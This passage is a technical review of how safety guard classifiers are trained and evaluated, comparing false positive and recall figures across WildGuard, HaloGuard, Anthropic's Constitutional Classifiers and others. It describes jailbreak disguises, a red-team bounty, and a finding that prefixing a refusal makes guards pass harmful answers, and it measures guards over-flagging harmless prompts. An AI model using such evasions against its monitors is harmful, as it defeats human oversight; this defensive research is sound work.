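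On a set with only harmful prompts, every flag is correct, so precision is 1 and F1 depends only on recall R:

F1 = 2R / (1 + R), so R = F1 / (2 − F1)

The HarmBench score of 98.9 therefore corresponds to a recall of about 98%, and 79.3 to about 66%. Without the plain synthetic data, WildGuard missed roughly 82 of the 239 harmful prompts instead of five. The 16,513 plain harmful prompts would be expected to prevent this loss of recall.

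This ablation removed both harmful and harmless prompts, which changed their ratio in the training data. The full data has about 118 harmful prompts for every 100 harmless ones, and the data without the plain synthetic prompts has about 78. A guard trained on the smaller set may simply be less likely to flag any prompt. That would explain both the lower recall on HarmBench and the better F1 on ToxicChat, where harmless prompts outnumber harmful ones by about seven to one and false positives therefore have a large effect on F1. The ablation also kept the 15,750 harmless prompts in disguised style, many of which the team had made from contrast prompts.

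The paper doesn't isolate the effect of the harmless contrast prompts because no ablation removes only them. Measuring that effect would require keeping the harmful data fixed, replacing the contrast prompts and their rewritten versions with the same number of ordinary harmless prompts, and comparing false positive rates at equal recall.

The ablations give some evidence that realistic prompts matter. Real users contributed only 1,888 prompts, about 2% of the training examples, but removing them lowered F1 by ten points on ToxicChat, which also consists of real users' prompts. The choice of base model mattered much less, with average F1 on the public sets staying between 85.9 and 87.0 across six models.

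### Training the same classifier on different data

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) comes closer to measuring what the data contribute. Islam and Surdeanu trained the same four small classifiers separately on WildGuardMix, Aegis 2.0 and ToxicChat. Two of the classifiers, called LEG, also learn to mark the words that make a prompt harmful, while the other two learn only the label. They tested all of them on XSTest and reported FPR and F1. Recall can be calculated from these two figures because the numbers of harmless and harmful prompts in XSTest are known.

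| Training data | FPR on XSTest | Recall on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 22.0–40.0% | 81.5–91.0% |
| ToxicChat | 6.8–12.4% | 58.5–71.5% |
| WildGuardMix | 1.6–6.4% | 80.0–88.5% |

The classifiers trained on WildGuardMix flag far fewer harmless prompts than those trained on Aegis 2.0 and catch about as many harmful ones, which changing the threshold alone would not normally achieve. The larger version of LEG does better on both measures when trained on WildGuardMix, with an FPR of 1.6% and a recall of 88.5%, compared with 22.0% and 81.5% when trained on Aegis 2.0. Learning to mark harmful words also helped this version, since a classifier of the same size without that task had an FPR of 6.4%. The task made no difference to the FPR of the smaller version.

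This is good evidence for WildGuardMix as a whole, but weaker evidence for contrast prompts, because the three datasets also differ in size, topics, style and labelling rules. XSTest isn't an independent test of a guard trained on WildGuardMix, because many of the contrast prompts follow XSTest's ten categories.

### LR-Guard

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LR-Guard, a larger guard from the same university, built to copy a slower model called Arbiter. Arbiter, from the same researchers' earlier paper *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), writes out the best harmless reading of a prompt, then the best harmful reading, and compares the two before deciding. This suits hard negatives, whose harmless reading is easy to overlook, but it takes nearly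 ten seconds per prompt.

LR-Guard replaces the written reasoning with 32 learned tokens, with eight for the harmless reading, eight for the harmful one and 16 for the comparison. Training moves the internal states at these tokens closer to those of Arbiter as it reasons. Where Arbiter reaches the wrong verdict, training excludes the verdict and the comparison and gives less weight to the two readings. LR-Guard takes about half a second, or 0.07 seconds if it returns only the verdict.

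Islam and colleagues compare the version trained on WildGuardMix with other guards on XSTest. They report precision and recall for every guard but FPR only for their own two. As with LEG, the missing FPRs can be calculated from precision, recall and the number of safe and unsafe prompts in the test.

| Guard | Harmless prompts flagged, of 250 | Harmful prompts missed, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 (3.2%) | 40 (20.0%) |
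| Llama Guard 4 | 17 (6.8%) | 45 (22.5%) |
| GradSafe | 24 (9.6%) | 13 (6.5%) |
| RLShield, Llama 3.1 version | 9 (3.6%) | 18 (9.0%) |
| Arbiter | 12 (4.8%) | 6 (3.0%) |
| LR-Guard | 10 (4.0%) | 9 (4.5%) |

Islam and colleagues present LR-Guard's FPR of 4.0% as an improvement on Arbiter's 4.8%, but LR-Guard wrongly flagged only two fewer harmless prompts and missed three more harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 and RLShield flagged slightly fewer harmless prompts than either. The advantage of LR-Guard and Arbiter, the two guards trained on WildGuardMix, is that they catch many more harmful prompts at a similar FPR.

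On other test sets, the same LR-Guard model has very different false positive rates.

| Test set | FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 4.00% | 95.50% |
| ToxicChat | 5.34% | 90.61% |
| WildGuard's own test | 6.08% | 86.60% |
| WildJailbreak | 9.05% | 96.70% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 40.11% | 94.05% |

The guard performs best on XSTest, whose categories shaped its training data. It flags about one in eleven harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, even though it trained on thousands of harmless prompts in the same disguised style. Its precision there is still 99% because the test has far more harmful prompts than harmless ones.

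The 40% false positive rate on Aegis 2.0 probably reflects different definitions of harm as well as real mistakes. A version of LR-Guard trained on Aegis 2.0 flagged 16% of the same harmless prompts, with a recall of 90%. There is also a mismatch in the other direction, since the LEG classifiers trained on Aegis 2.0 did badly on XSTest. Contrast prompts teach a guard one team's definition of harm. An operator who defines harm differently will see false positives that more examples of the same kind won't remove.

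### WildGuard on ordinary text

The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives WildGuard's false positive rates on ordinary text, using five public datasets of mathematics, programming, science and general questions that should contain almost nothing harmful. Averaged over the five datasets, WildGuard flagged 0.32% of the questions and 0.20% of models' answers to them, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 0.06% and 0.07%. If the question rates held for the million prompts in the first section's example, WildGuard would flag about 3,200 harmless prompts and Llama Guard 3 about 600.

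These datasets contain few alarming words, so they are a poor test of hard cases. WildGuard flagged 23% of the harmless prompts in PHTest, roughly 70 times its rate on ordinary questions, so contrast prompts did not eliminate its reliance on alarming cues.

### ExpGuard: finance, medicine and law

Specialist language creates a different problem, because a guard may not understand the terms. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction applied to an asset's value to allow for risk, so someone who asks how to hide large haircuts is asking for help misleading investors. *ExpGuard*, which researchers at KAIST and KakaoBank presented at ICLR 2026, extends WildGuardMix's general approach to finance, medicine and law. The researchers mainly aimed to catch harm that other guards miss, rather than to reduce false positives.

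The team began with more than 750,000 titles of Wikipedia pages in the three fields. Automatic filters removed people, organisations and places, GPT-4o selected terms that could appear in harmful requests, and three people reviewed the rest, which left 2,646 terms. GPT-4o then wrote harmful prompts from each term and the summary of its Wikipedia article. For the harmless prompts, it turned Wikipedia articles into questions with answers, and the team kept only the questions. The examples that guided GPT-4o are close to matched pairs. For the term "shell company", the harmful one is about how to register such a company to hide illicit funds, and the harmless one is about how to set up a legitimate offshore company.

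Three language models from different developers then sorted each text into one of 13 categories of harm or marked it harmless. The team kept a text only if at least two models chose the same category and the result matched its intended label. This removes many doubtful labels, but it may also remove the ambiguous texts near the boundary that a guard could learn most from. Some of the remaining labels are debatable. One harmful example asks how to place bets with several bookmakers for a guaranteed profit, though the team notes in its explanation that this isn't always illegal.

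The training set has 56,653 examples, of which 19,907 come from the three fields. The rest are real users' prompts and texts written by people, in much larger numbers than in WildGuardMix. On the team's own test of specialist texts, ExpGuard reached an F1 of 93.3 for prompts, compared with 84.4 for WildGuard. Trained without the specialist data, ExpGuard scored 85.3. This comparison again removed the harmful and harmless specialist examples together, so the contribution of the harmless ones is unknown. The test also comes from the same process as the training data. In both, the harmful prompts follow templates for requests and commands, while the harmless ones come from encyclopaedia articles, so a guard could score well partly by recognising the style.

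On XSTest, WildGuard scored an F1 of 94.5, ExpGuard 92.9 and Llama Guard 3 88.4. ExpGuard came close to WildGuard without any training prompts modelled on XSTest's categories, perhaps partly because a larger share of its training data was real and human-written text. Guards with similar F1 scores can still flag different numbers of harmless prompts.

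## Pairing every harmful category with a harmless counterpart

WildGuardMix and ExpGuard contain many hard negatives, but neither ensures that every harmful topic in its training data also appears in harmless text. The company Astroware made this a rule for HaloGuard 1.0, an open-weights prompt guard it released in July 2026. Astroware first wrote a constitution, a document describing what the guard should block and allow, and then had language models generate training prompts from that document. It took this method from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and extended it to 29 kinds of harm, from chemical weapons to copyright infringement.

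The constitution has 46 policies, 17 of which cover ordinary harmless use such as cooking and programming. The policies divide into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories, whereas the developers count about nine to 14 categories in earlier open guards. This finer division makes it easier to write hard negatives. The harmless counterpart of "violence" is hard to identify, but a narrow subcategory such as the use of accelerants in arson has obvious harmless counterparts, including the work of fire investigators.

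### Boundary and baseline false positives

The developers distinguish two kinds of false positive. A boundary false positive is a harmless prompt close to a specific harm, such as a question about defending a network against malware or a clinical discussion of eating disorders. A baseline false positive is an ordinary prompt that is not close to any particular harm but has a surface feature that the guard associates with harm, such as an aggressive tone, odd formatting or an alarming word used in an innocent sense.

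Each kind of false positive needs its own training data. Ordinary prompts rarely mention malware, so a guard needs harmless text about malware to learn not to flag harmless questions about it. But those examples won't help when a customer complains about a late parcel in angry capitals. The guard also has to train on angry, untidy text labelled as harmless. Everyday prompts are still useful because they teach the guard how common harmless text is. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, a guard trained on too few of them becomes too cautious, and tests made of harmful prompts don't reveal the problem.

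The training data therefore has boundary prompts for each of the 29 harmful policies and ordinary prompts for the other 17. The developers chose the ordinary prompts deliberately. One category, for example, consists of prompts that look like jailbreak attempts because they use role play or claims of authority, but have a harmless purpose. Boundary and ordinary prompts overlap in places. Innocent uses of alarming words count as ordinary, but the violence policy lists business idioms such as "kill it in the market" among its boundary cases.

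### From an arson entry to a training pair

Every subcategory entry in the constitution has the same fields. These are the fields for accelerants, a subcategory of arson in the violence policy.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Shared words | "accelerant", "flammable liquid", "pour pattern", "ignition point" |
| Likely confusions | Analysing fire investigation reports, detecting accelerants in forensic science, campfire skills, fire science education |
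| Type of request | Direct, role play, hypothetical |
| Level of detail | Overview, step by step, technical |
| Format | Prose, list, question and answer |

The shared words are those a guard might wrongly treat as proof of arson. The likely confusions are the harmless uses closest to the harm, so developers can base the harmless counterpart on them.

Each harmless twin takes one of nine legitimate angles: legal, historical, scientific, statistical, journalistic, policy, clinical or forensic, detection or enforcement, and etymological. For the arson entry, a forensic twin could cover how laboratories confirm that an accelerant was present at a fire. Each twin's specification lists a topic and four to six real laws, court cases, agencies, datasets or incidents. The developers checked these references with a search tool and corrected errors in about 3% of them. The software that compiles the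 data stops with an error if any harmful subcategory lacks a twin.

A single request to a language model produces a harmful prompt and its harmless counterpart. The request includes a real prompt as a style example, so that the two prompts have a similar tone and length, which keeps these features from revealing the label. Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B*, the model card for the smaller version, illustrates the intended result with two prompts about chlorine gas. The guard assigns a 0.99 probability of harm to a request to make the gas and hurt colleagues, and 0.02 to a history student's question about what inspectors found in Syria.

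A harmless counterpart that is too general teaches the guard nothing about the boundary, and one that contains usable instructions teaches it that harmful content is harmless. Each specification therefore ends with an instruction to leave out operational detail, and the generation prompt excludes harmful requests disguised as fiction or history. A later check rejects or rewrites counterparts that still contain usable instructions. When the counterparts for one policy keep failing this check, the developers take this as a sign that the policy or the generation prompt is badly written.

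The developers also disguise some prompts with simple encodings such as Base64 and more than 60 attack patterns, such as false claims of authorisation. They apply the same disguises to harmful and harmless prompts, for the same reason as the WildGuard team. The entries are less balanced. The arson entry allows 27 combinations of request, detail and format, while the business idioms entry allows only two, both direct requests for an overview. If the finished data keep this difference, a guard could learn to associate role play or step-by-step requests with harm. The paper doesn't report a test for this.

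### Keeping each pair in one split

HaloGuard's developers split their data into training and evaluation sets by concept, so a harmful prompt, its harmless twin, every disguised version of either and all their translations go into the same set.

The compiler uses an identifier for each concept to decide which part of the split its prompts go in, so related texts stay together and the same data and settings always give the same split. If prompts were assigned individually, a guard could recognise a test prompt because it had trained on a translation of it. A harmless twin in the test set would also distort the score if the guard had trained on the harmful prompt, which shares its topic and vocabulary. A search for duplicates can't prevent this, since the two prompts in a pair are different texts.

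The released corpus has 1,259,451 prompts.

| Kind of prompt | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% |
| Harmless, boundary | 602,769 | 47.9% |
| Harmless, ordinary | 216,137 | 17.2% |

The one-to-one rule applies to subcategories, and many individual prompts have no partner. The developers compiled the release from a pool of at least 623,000 prompts, of which 155,769 are harmless counterparts and 231,231 are linked to a partner.

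The mixture also varies by language. Among the English prompts, 45.4% are harmful, 46.7% are boundary cases and only 7.9% are ordinary. The developers had aimed for 30% ordinary prompts in an English-only version. The paper doesn't report an FPR on everyday traffic, so it's unclear whether 7.9% is enough to prevent baseline errors.

### Scores against other guards

The developers tested both sizes of HaloGuard (0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters) on seven public sets of English prompts. They report the FPR and the share of harmful prompts missed only for their own models.

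| Guard | Parameters | Average F1 | FPR | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 4 billion | 92.1 | 4.7% (3.5% in the abstract) | 7.7% |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 0.8 billion | 90.9 | 4.3% | 9.5% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 87.0 | – | – |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 86.2 | – | – |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 85.8 | – | – |
| NemoGuard | 8 billion | 82.9 | – | – |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 75.9 | – | – |
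| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 70.0 | – | – |

All these figures come from the developer's own report. Without error rates for the rival guards, the table can't show whether HaloGuard flags fewer harmless prompts than they do at the same recall.

The two FPRs for the larger model also lead to different conclusions. The results table gives 4.7%, with 7.7% of harmful prompts missed. The abstract gives 3.5%, which a later table pairs with 9.6% missed. These could be results from one model at two thresholds. At an FPR of 4.7%, the larger model catches more harmful prompts than the smaller one but flags slightly more harmless ones. At 3.5%, it flags fewer harmless prompts than the smaller model and misses about as many harmful ones. Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0-4B*, the larger model's card, notes that the figures conflict and uses 4.7%.

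HaloGuard's corpus drew on training data from four of the seven test sets or their sister sets. The developers used WildGuardMix, ToxicChat and both versions of Aegis as models of style and as hard negatives, and they state that they used only the training portions. Even so, a guard can learn how a dataset's annotators decide what counts as harmful. The smaller HaloGuard's largest leads over the best rival are 7.9 points on ToxicChat and 7.0 on WildGuard's test. Its lead is 2.7 points on OpenAI's moderation set, which is not among the listed sources, and it trails Qwen3Guard on the first Aegis set. Some rivals had the same advantage, since WildGuard also trained on WildGuardMix.

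The table also uses Qwen3Guard's strict mode. In loose mode, Qwen3Guard would nearly match the smaller HaloGuard on ToxicChat but trail it by more than ten points on the first Aegis set. HaloGuard's advantage is that a single setting works fairly well on both.

None of this shows how much the pairs contribute, because neither the paper nor its appendices include an ablation that removes the harmless counterparts or replaces them with unpaired harmless prompts. The large corpus, the detailed constitution and the borrowed training data could each explain part of the result.

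### Translating only the harmful side

Harmless examples have to match harmful ones in more than vocabulary, as the developers learned when they added other languages. A guard trained only on English missed far more harmful prompts when they were translated, so the developers added translated harmful prompts to the training data. Non-Latin scripts then appeared mainly under the harmful label, and the guard began to treat the script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty.

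To fix this, the developers translated each harmful prompt and its harmless counterpart into 46 languages. When they merged all the translations without limits, harmless translated prompts made up 65.6% of the pool, and the guard caught fewer harmful prompts in English. They then capped the number of prompts from each subcategory in each language, which reduced that share to 44.7%.

Translation also introduces errors in the labels. Language models sometimes refuse to translate a harmful prompt, and one such refusal, written in Swahili, passed an English keyword filter and entered the data as a harmless example. The developers now compare the meaning of each translation with 16 typical refusals and drop any that are too similar. In most languages, refusals reduce the number of harmful prompts by between 5% and 20%.

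In the developers' multilingual results, false positive rates are moderate for the Chinese, Japanese and Korean group, the Arabic-script group and the European group, but very high for Indic and Southeast Asian languages.

| Languages | FPR, 0.8 billion | FPR, 4 billion | Harmful prompts missed, 0.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| European | 16.2% | 12.7% | 1.0% |
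| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 17.6% | 1.4% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 52.6% | 8.7% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 60.7% | 5.8% |

The paper presents these as results on the developers' own data, but the averages it gives match the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, a public test set. If that is the source, "Indic" means only Hindi and "Southeast Asian" means only Thai. The English row differs greatly from the 4.3% FPR and 9.5% missed harm on the seven English sets. The prompts differ, and the threshold may have been lower.

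The developers attribute the high rates in the last two groups to a shortage of harmful examples in those languages, but their own figures don't support this. Harmful prompts make up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, but only 25.4% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, where the FPR is about a third as high. The cause could also be poorer translations or a base model that is weaker in Hindi and Thai.

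### Pairing harmful and harmless answers

The closest thing to an ablation comes from *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), which describes Astroware's next guard, a classifier that checks answers as the assistant writes them. In an early experiment, the team relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as harmless without adding matching harmful ones. The false positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points, apparently because the guard began to treat whole topics as harmless. The team didn't repeat the experiment with matching harmful answers, so some of the loss may have come from relabelling answers whose original label was correct.

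Guards that classify answers also have a third kind of false positive, in which they flag a harmless answer because of the prompt before it. The team tested for this with 332 pairs of answers, one harmful and one harmless, to the same prompt. The guard, trained on 478,532 answers, flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the harmless one. This suggests that it was classifying the prompt, which the two answers share. Almost all the harmful answers in its training data were harmful from the first word, so training did little to make it use the rest of the answer.

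The team then generated 106,043 new answers, about half of them harmful, and paired every harmless answer with a harmful one to the same prompt. About half of the harmful answers begin harmlessly and turn harmful later. In an earlier attempt, different models wrote the two answers in each pair. The guard's accuracy on the test pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average F1 on six public test sets improved by only 0.16 points. The team suspects that the guard had partly learned to tell the two models' styles apart, so one model now writes both answers.

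In one round, training on good pairs did not by itself improve the guard. Retraining from scratch on the old and new data together gave an average F1 of 70.7, below the original's 72.8, and further training the original on the pairs alone gave 69.1. Averaging the weights of the original guard and the further-trained one raised F1 to 83.6 in the released version.

| Test set | FPR before | FPR after | Missed harm before | Missed harm after |
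|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six sets | 23.0% | 14.3% | 30.2% | 19.5% |
| XSTest answers | 14.1% | 5.4% | 14.1% | 6.4% |
| WildGuard's test | 14.1% | 4.9% | 28.7% | 30.1% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 27.7% | 27.0% | 23.9% | 7.9% |

Both kinds of error fell overall, so a higher threshold can't explain the gain. On individual test sets, though, the pairs sometimes reduced only one kind. The results are also somewhat optimistic, because the team chose which pairs to generate based on the first guard's errors on these same six test sets. They excluded copies and near-copies of the test answers, but the new data still targeted weaknesses the tests had revealed.

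Refusals also need harmful counterparts in the training data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that none of the answers to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix both refuses and is harmful. A guard trained on such data can learn that a refusal makes an answer harmless. Adding a one-sentence refusal to the start of a harmful answer changed some verdicts to harmless in all seven guards for which the paper gives results. An earlier version of Astroware's answer guard had the same weakness, and Lenin and colleagues countered it with harmful answers that first refuse and then comply.

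### Pairs in other systems

Studies of related systems have directly compared training with and without pairs. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained an assistant to refuse certain requests, such as writing political persuasion, while still explaining the same events and institutions. Adding pairs of this kind sharply reduced mistaken refusals near the boundary, with or without the other training data, and refusal of the harmful requests stayed high. This ablation tests the pairs themselves, but it covers the assistant's own refusals rather than a guard classifier's decisions.

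*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) tested a reasoning model on 150 harmful prompts and 150 harmless rewrites that kept the alarming words. After ordinary safety training, the model refused 94.67% of the harmless rewrites. With a method that includes training on such rewrites, it refused 32.67% and resisted the harmful prompts almost as well as before. The model still refused nearly a third of the harmless test prompts even though the same procedure produced them and the training data, which favours the method.

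For image guards, *SafetyPairs* (2025) edited unsafe images into similar safe ones and added these to training sets of two to 32 images per class. Simple classifiers trained on the enlarged sets did better on unseen images. Pairs may be most useful when examples are scarce, although the classifiers trained with pairs also had more training images.

*Shieldstral* (2026) describes another way to make pairs, by keeping the text fixed and changing the question. The guard might see the same violent message twice, once with a question about whether it promotes violence (yes) and once with a question about a category it doesn't violate (no). This teaches the guard to tell kinds of harm apart, but the training set would still need harmless messages labeled as harmless, such as one about a fire investigation.

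## The harmless constitution in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

HaloGuard's developers took the idea of a written constitution from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair of guards that check Claude's prompts and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that get an assistant to answer most of the harmful questions in a field, because a person without expertise would need many correct answers in a row to make such a weapon. The first version resisted these attacks well but refused almost half of ordinary traffic, so the team had to make the guards far more precise about what they should allow.

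### Two lists and the data generated from them

Anthropic's constitution consists of a list of restricted content and a list of permitted content, and the permitted list is called the harmless constitution. These are sample categories for chemical weapons.

| Permitted | Restricted |
|---|---|
| Common medications | Acquiring restricted chemicals |
| Properties of household chemicals | Purifying restricted chemicals |
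| High-school chemistry | Scaling up production of restricted chemicals |

The full harmless constitution for chemical weapons has dozens of entries in each of three groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Harmless chemistry | Fermentation, water treatment, the colours of fireworks, laboratory safety |
| Harmless, other subjects | Gardening advice, film reviews, purification of natural gas, scaling up farm production |
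| Harmful, but unrelated to chemical weapons | Fake identity documents, ransomware, insider trading |

The chemistry entries are hard negatives by topic. Some entries in the second group are hard negatives by wording, because "purification" and "scaling up production" also appear in the restricted list. In the third group, "harmless" means only that a request is outside this guard's subject, so a request for ransomware counts as a harmless training example and is left to Claude's own safety training. Without such examples, the guard could learn to flag any sign of bad intentions. The lists do not pair each restricted category with its own harmless counterpart, an approach HaloGuard's developers later took.

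The team turns the lists into training data in five steps.

1. A language model trained to be helpful, without the usual training to refuse, writes prompts that span the categories.
2. The same model writes both harmful and harmless answers to each prompt, so answers on one subject appear under both labels.
3. Another model removes accidental refusals.
4. Software translates and paraphrases the texts, varies the instructions that precede a conversation, and rewrites some texts in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic describes this step, in its own summary of the method, as applying to every class of content, harmless ones included.
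5. The team adds a fixed pool of harmless prompts and answers. Outside contractors supplied these, so the pool contains no conversations from Claude's users.

### Separate classifiers for prompts and answers

The input classifier is a language model that works much like Llama Guard. It reads the conversation inside a fixed set of instructions and predicts the words of a verdict. The instructions tell it to flag requests for information that could help someone cause widespread harm with chemical weapons. They also tell it to flag completely unintelligible text and any conversation that sets up a cipher or private language, whatever the content. Someone who invents a secret alphabet for a children's game would therefore trigger it. The team accepted this false positive in advance, and training on additional harmless examples would not remove it unless the rule also changed.

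The output classifier has to work while Claude is still writing. It gives a score after every token, and if the score passes the threshold, the system stops the answer. Training minimises

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over every position t in the answer

where y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, p_t is the probability of harm that the classifier gives after t tokens, and BCE is the logistic loss. L_NTP is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and λ sets its weight. At first p_t is the classifier's score at position t. Over the first three quarters of training, the team gradually replaces it with the highest score so far. This matches actual use, because one high score is enough to end the answer and the system cannot take that decision back. It also means that late in training, a harmless answer corrects the classifier only at its most alarming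 point. If an answer about pesticides scores 0.1 throughout except for one sentence at 0.8, the correction falls on that sentence.

To check that the system stops answers early enough, the team cut off 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts where the output classifier would have stopped them, unless the input classifier had already acted. A language model judged 117 of the truncated answers harmful, or 1.17% of all the attempts.

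### Refusals fall from 44% to under 2%

The prototype used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard the same model. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to participants who could get answers to ten harmful questions with one strategy. Participants spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours trying, but none of their 113 reports contained a strategy that worked on all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded one to count. However, the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Almost all of that traffic is harmless, so the prototype was unusable in practice.

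The team then applied an improved method to the same restricted topics. Refusals fell to about 1.74% of traffic, and the new classifiers resisted a sample of the participants' attacks at least as well as the prototype had. Reducing refusals just by raising a threshold would normally have let more attacks through, so the classifiers must have improved. However, the participants had designed their attacks against the prototype, and nobody had spent thousands of hours looking for weaknesses in the new version.

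A third system covers only chemical weapons. On 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points over Claude without classifiers, or about 19 extra refusals. With so few refusals, the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points from sampling error alone. On attacks built with methods absent from the training data, Claude blocked 95% with the classifiers and 14% without them.

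| System | Topics | Refusals on Claude.ai traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 44% |
| Improved method | The same | About 1.74% |
| Improved method | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |

The last two rows differ in scope, so the drop from 1.74% to 0.38 points does not show further progress. The difference between the first two rows has several causes. Sharma and colleagues cite a much larger harmless constitution, new thresholds and more kinds of augmentation. An appendix on the chemical-weapons version also lists more training data and better training settings. The classifiers also changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, which reduced costs but probably did not help accuracy, since larger classifiers did better in the team's other tests. The figures cannot show how much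 of the fall in refusals came from the harmless data.

### Setting thresholds under three limits

The chemical-weapons system has two classifiers, each with its own threshold, and blocks a conversation if either classifier flags it. The team tried many combinations of thresholds, kept those that met three limits on harmless text, and chose the one that caught the most attacks.

| Harmless text | Limit for the whole system |
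|---|---|
| WildChat, conversations with several turns | FPR at most 0.5 points above Claude alone |
| WildChat, single prompts | FPR at most 5% |
| OR-Bench | FPR at most 5 points above Claude alone |

The limit for OR-Bench is ten times as loose as the one for longer WildChat conversations. This makes sense because prompts like those in OR-Bench are rare in ordinary use, and a guard tuned to make almost no errors on them would miss more attacks. Because the thresholds must satisfy these limits, most of the paper's comparisons concern robustness, meaning the recall on attacks at those thresholds. The paper describes the attacks behind the 95% figure as a subset of the collection used to choose thresholds, so it may be slightly optimistic.

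### Training without the harmless constitution

To measure the effect of the harmless constitution, Sharma and colleagues retrained the classifiers without the data generated from it. They kept the fixed pool of harmless text, so the classifiers still trained on many harmless examples. Including the constitution's data improved robustness by over 40%.

Harmless training examples help a guard catch attacks because they let the team lower the threshold without exceeding its false-positive limit. Suppose the team allows five false positives on 1,000 harmless prompts, and the sixth-highest score among those prompts is 0.9. The threshold has to be above 0.9, and every attack with a lower score gets through. If training on harmless chemistry lowers that sixth-highest score to 0.6, the team can set the threshold just above 0.6 and catch the attacks that score between 0.6 and 0.9.

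An operator could use the same improvement to reduce false positives instead. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful texts are each normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with means of 0 and 3 respectively, and better training raises the mean for harmful texts to 4.

| Classifier | Threshold | FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.58 | 0.5% | 66% |
| After, with the same FPR | 2.58 | 0.5% | 92% |
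| After, with an FPR of 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.1% | 82% |
| After, with the same recall | 3.58 | 0.017% | 66% |

The last three rows describe one classifier. Its developer can correctly report either that recall rose from 66% to 92% or that false positives fell to about a thirtieth of their former number. This doesn't depend on the bell curves. If a new classifier has higher recall at the same FPR, the operator can raise its threshold until recall is back at the old level, which never flags more harmless texts. How far the FPR falls depends on how many harmless texts score between the two thresholds. The 40% gain therefore implies that the harmless constitution can reduce false positives, but the gain alone isn't enough to calculate by how much.

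This is better evidence for harmless training data than WildGuard's ablations, which removed harmful and harmless prompts together. But the team did not replace the missing data with an equal amount of ordinary harmless text, so the gain could come partly from having more harmless examples of any kind.

A second ablation removed one group of the harmless constitution at a time. Removing any group lowered performance, especially for the output classifier, and no single group mattered most to both classifiers. Harmless chemistry, the group closest to the restricted topics, was not clearly more valuable than the rest. This fits what HaloGuard's developers found, that a guard needs ordinary harmless text as well as hard negatives.

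The starting model also affected the boundary. Classifiers built from a model trained only to predict text did better than those built from the finished Claude 3.5 Haiku. Sharma and colleagues suspect that safety training leaves tendencies that conflict with the constitution, such as treating every discussion of explosives as harmful. A developer who starts from a finished assistant may have to use some of the harmless data to undo them.

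### Adding categories the guard over-refuses

The harmless constitution also gives developers a way to correct a guard after training. They look for subjects on which the current classifier flags too much harmless text, add those subjects to the constitution, generate new examples and retrain. This loop reduced false positives in preliminary experiments, although Sharma and colleagues give no figures. PIGuard's developers did something similar with individual words. With categories, developers can correct errors that no single word causes, and they can generate any number of examples in many languages and styles from a new line in the constitution.

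Harmless examples can be too similar to harmful ones, however. The prototype's training data included attacks that a language model had generated automatically. To keep the two labels balanced, the team could add about as many harmless conversations on dangerous topics, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, they generally made up less than 2% of the training data. The team left both out of the chemical-weapons version because early experiments showed that the harmless conversations were too similar to restricted content and made the labels less reliable.

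The generated attacks also caused false positives. Some had drifted so far from the original harmful question that their answers no longer contained the dangerous information, but they were still labeled harmful. Classifiers trained on all the attacks refused too much. The team then compared each answer with an unrestricted model's answer to the original question and kept the attack only if the two overlapped enough. Removing mislabeled harmful examples can therefore reduce false positives, as adding harmless examples can.

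### Higher rates on chemistry questions

The average increase in refusals over all traffic understates the effect on users who discuss chemistry. Sharma and colleagues selected 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, half of them single prompts and half longer exchanges. Claude itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, nearly doubling the total. That increase is about nine times the 0.38-point increase on general traffic. Some of the blocks may have been correct, because the prompt used to select the conversations checked only whether they were about chemistry.

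The classifiers flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. Advanced chemistry shares much more vocabulary with weapons production than school chemistry does, and the harmless constitution mainly lists everyday and school-level subjects. But it also lists chromatography, metallurgy and nanomaterials, so missing categories are unlikely to fully explain the difference.

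Sharma and colleagues attribute the high rate to the classifier's limited understanding and expect it to fall as models improve. In their comparison at equal recall, larger classifiers generally flagged fewer chemistry questions. But that recall was only 20%, far below the level a working guard needs, and the advantage of size could be smaller at higher recall.

### Prompted classifiers as baselines

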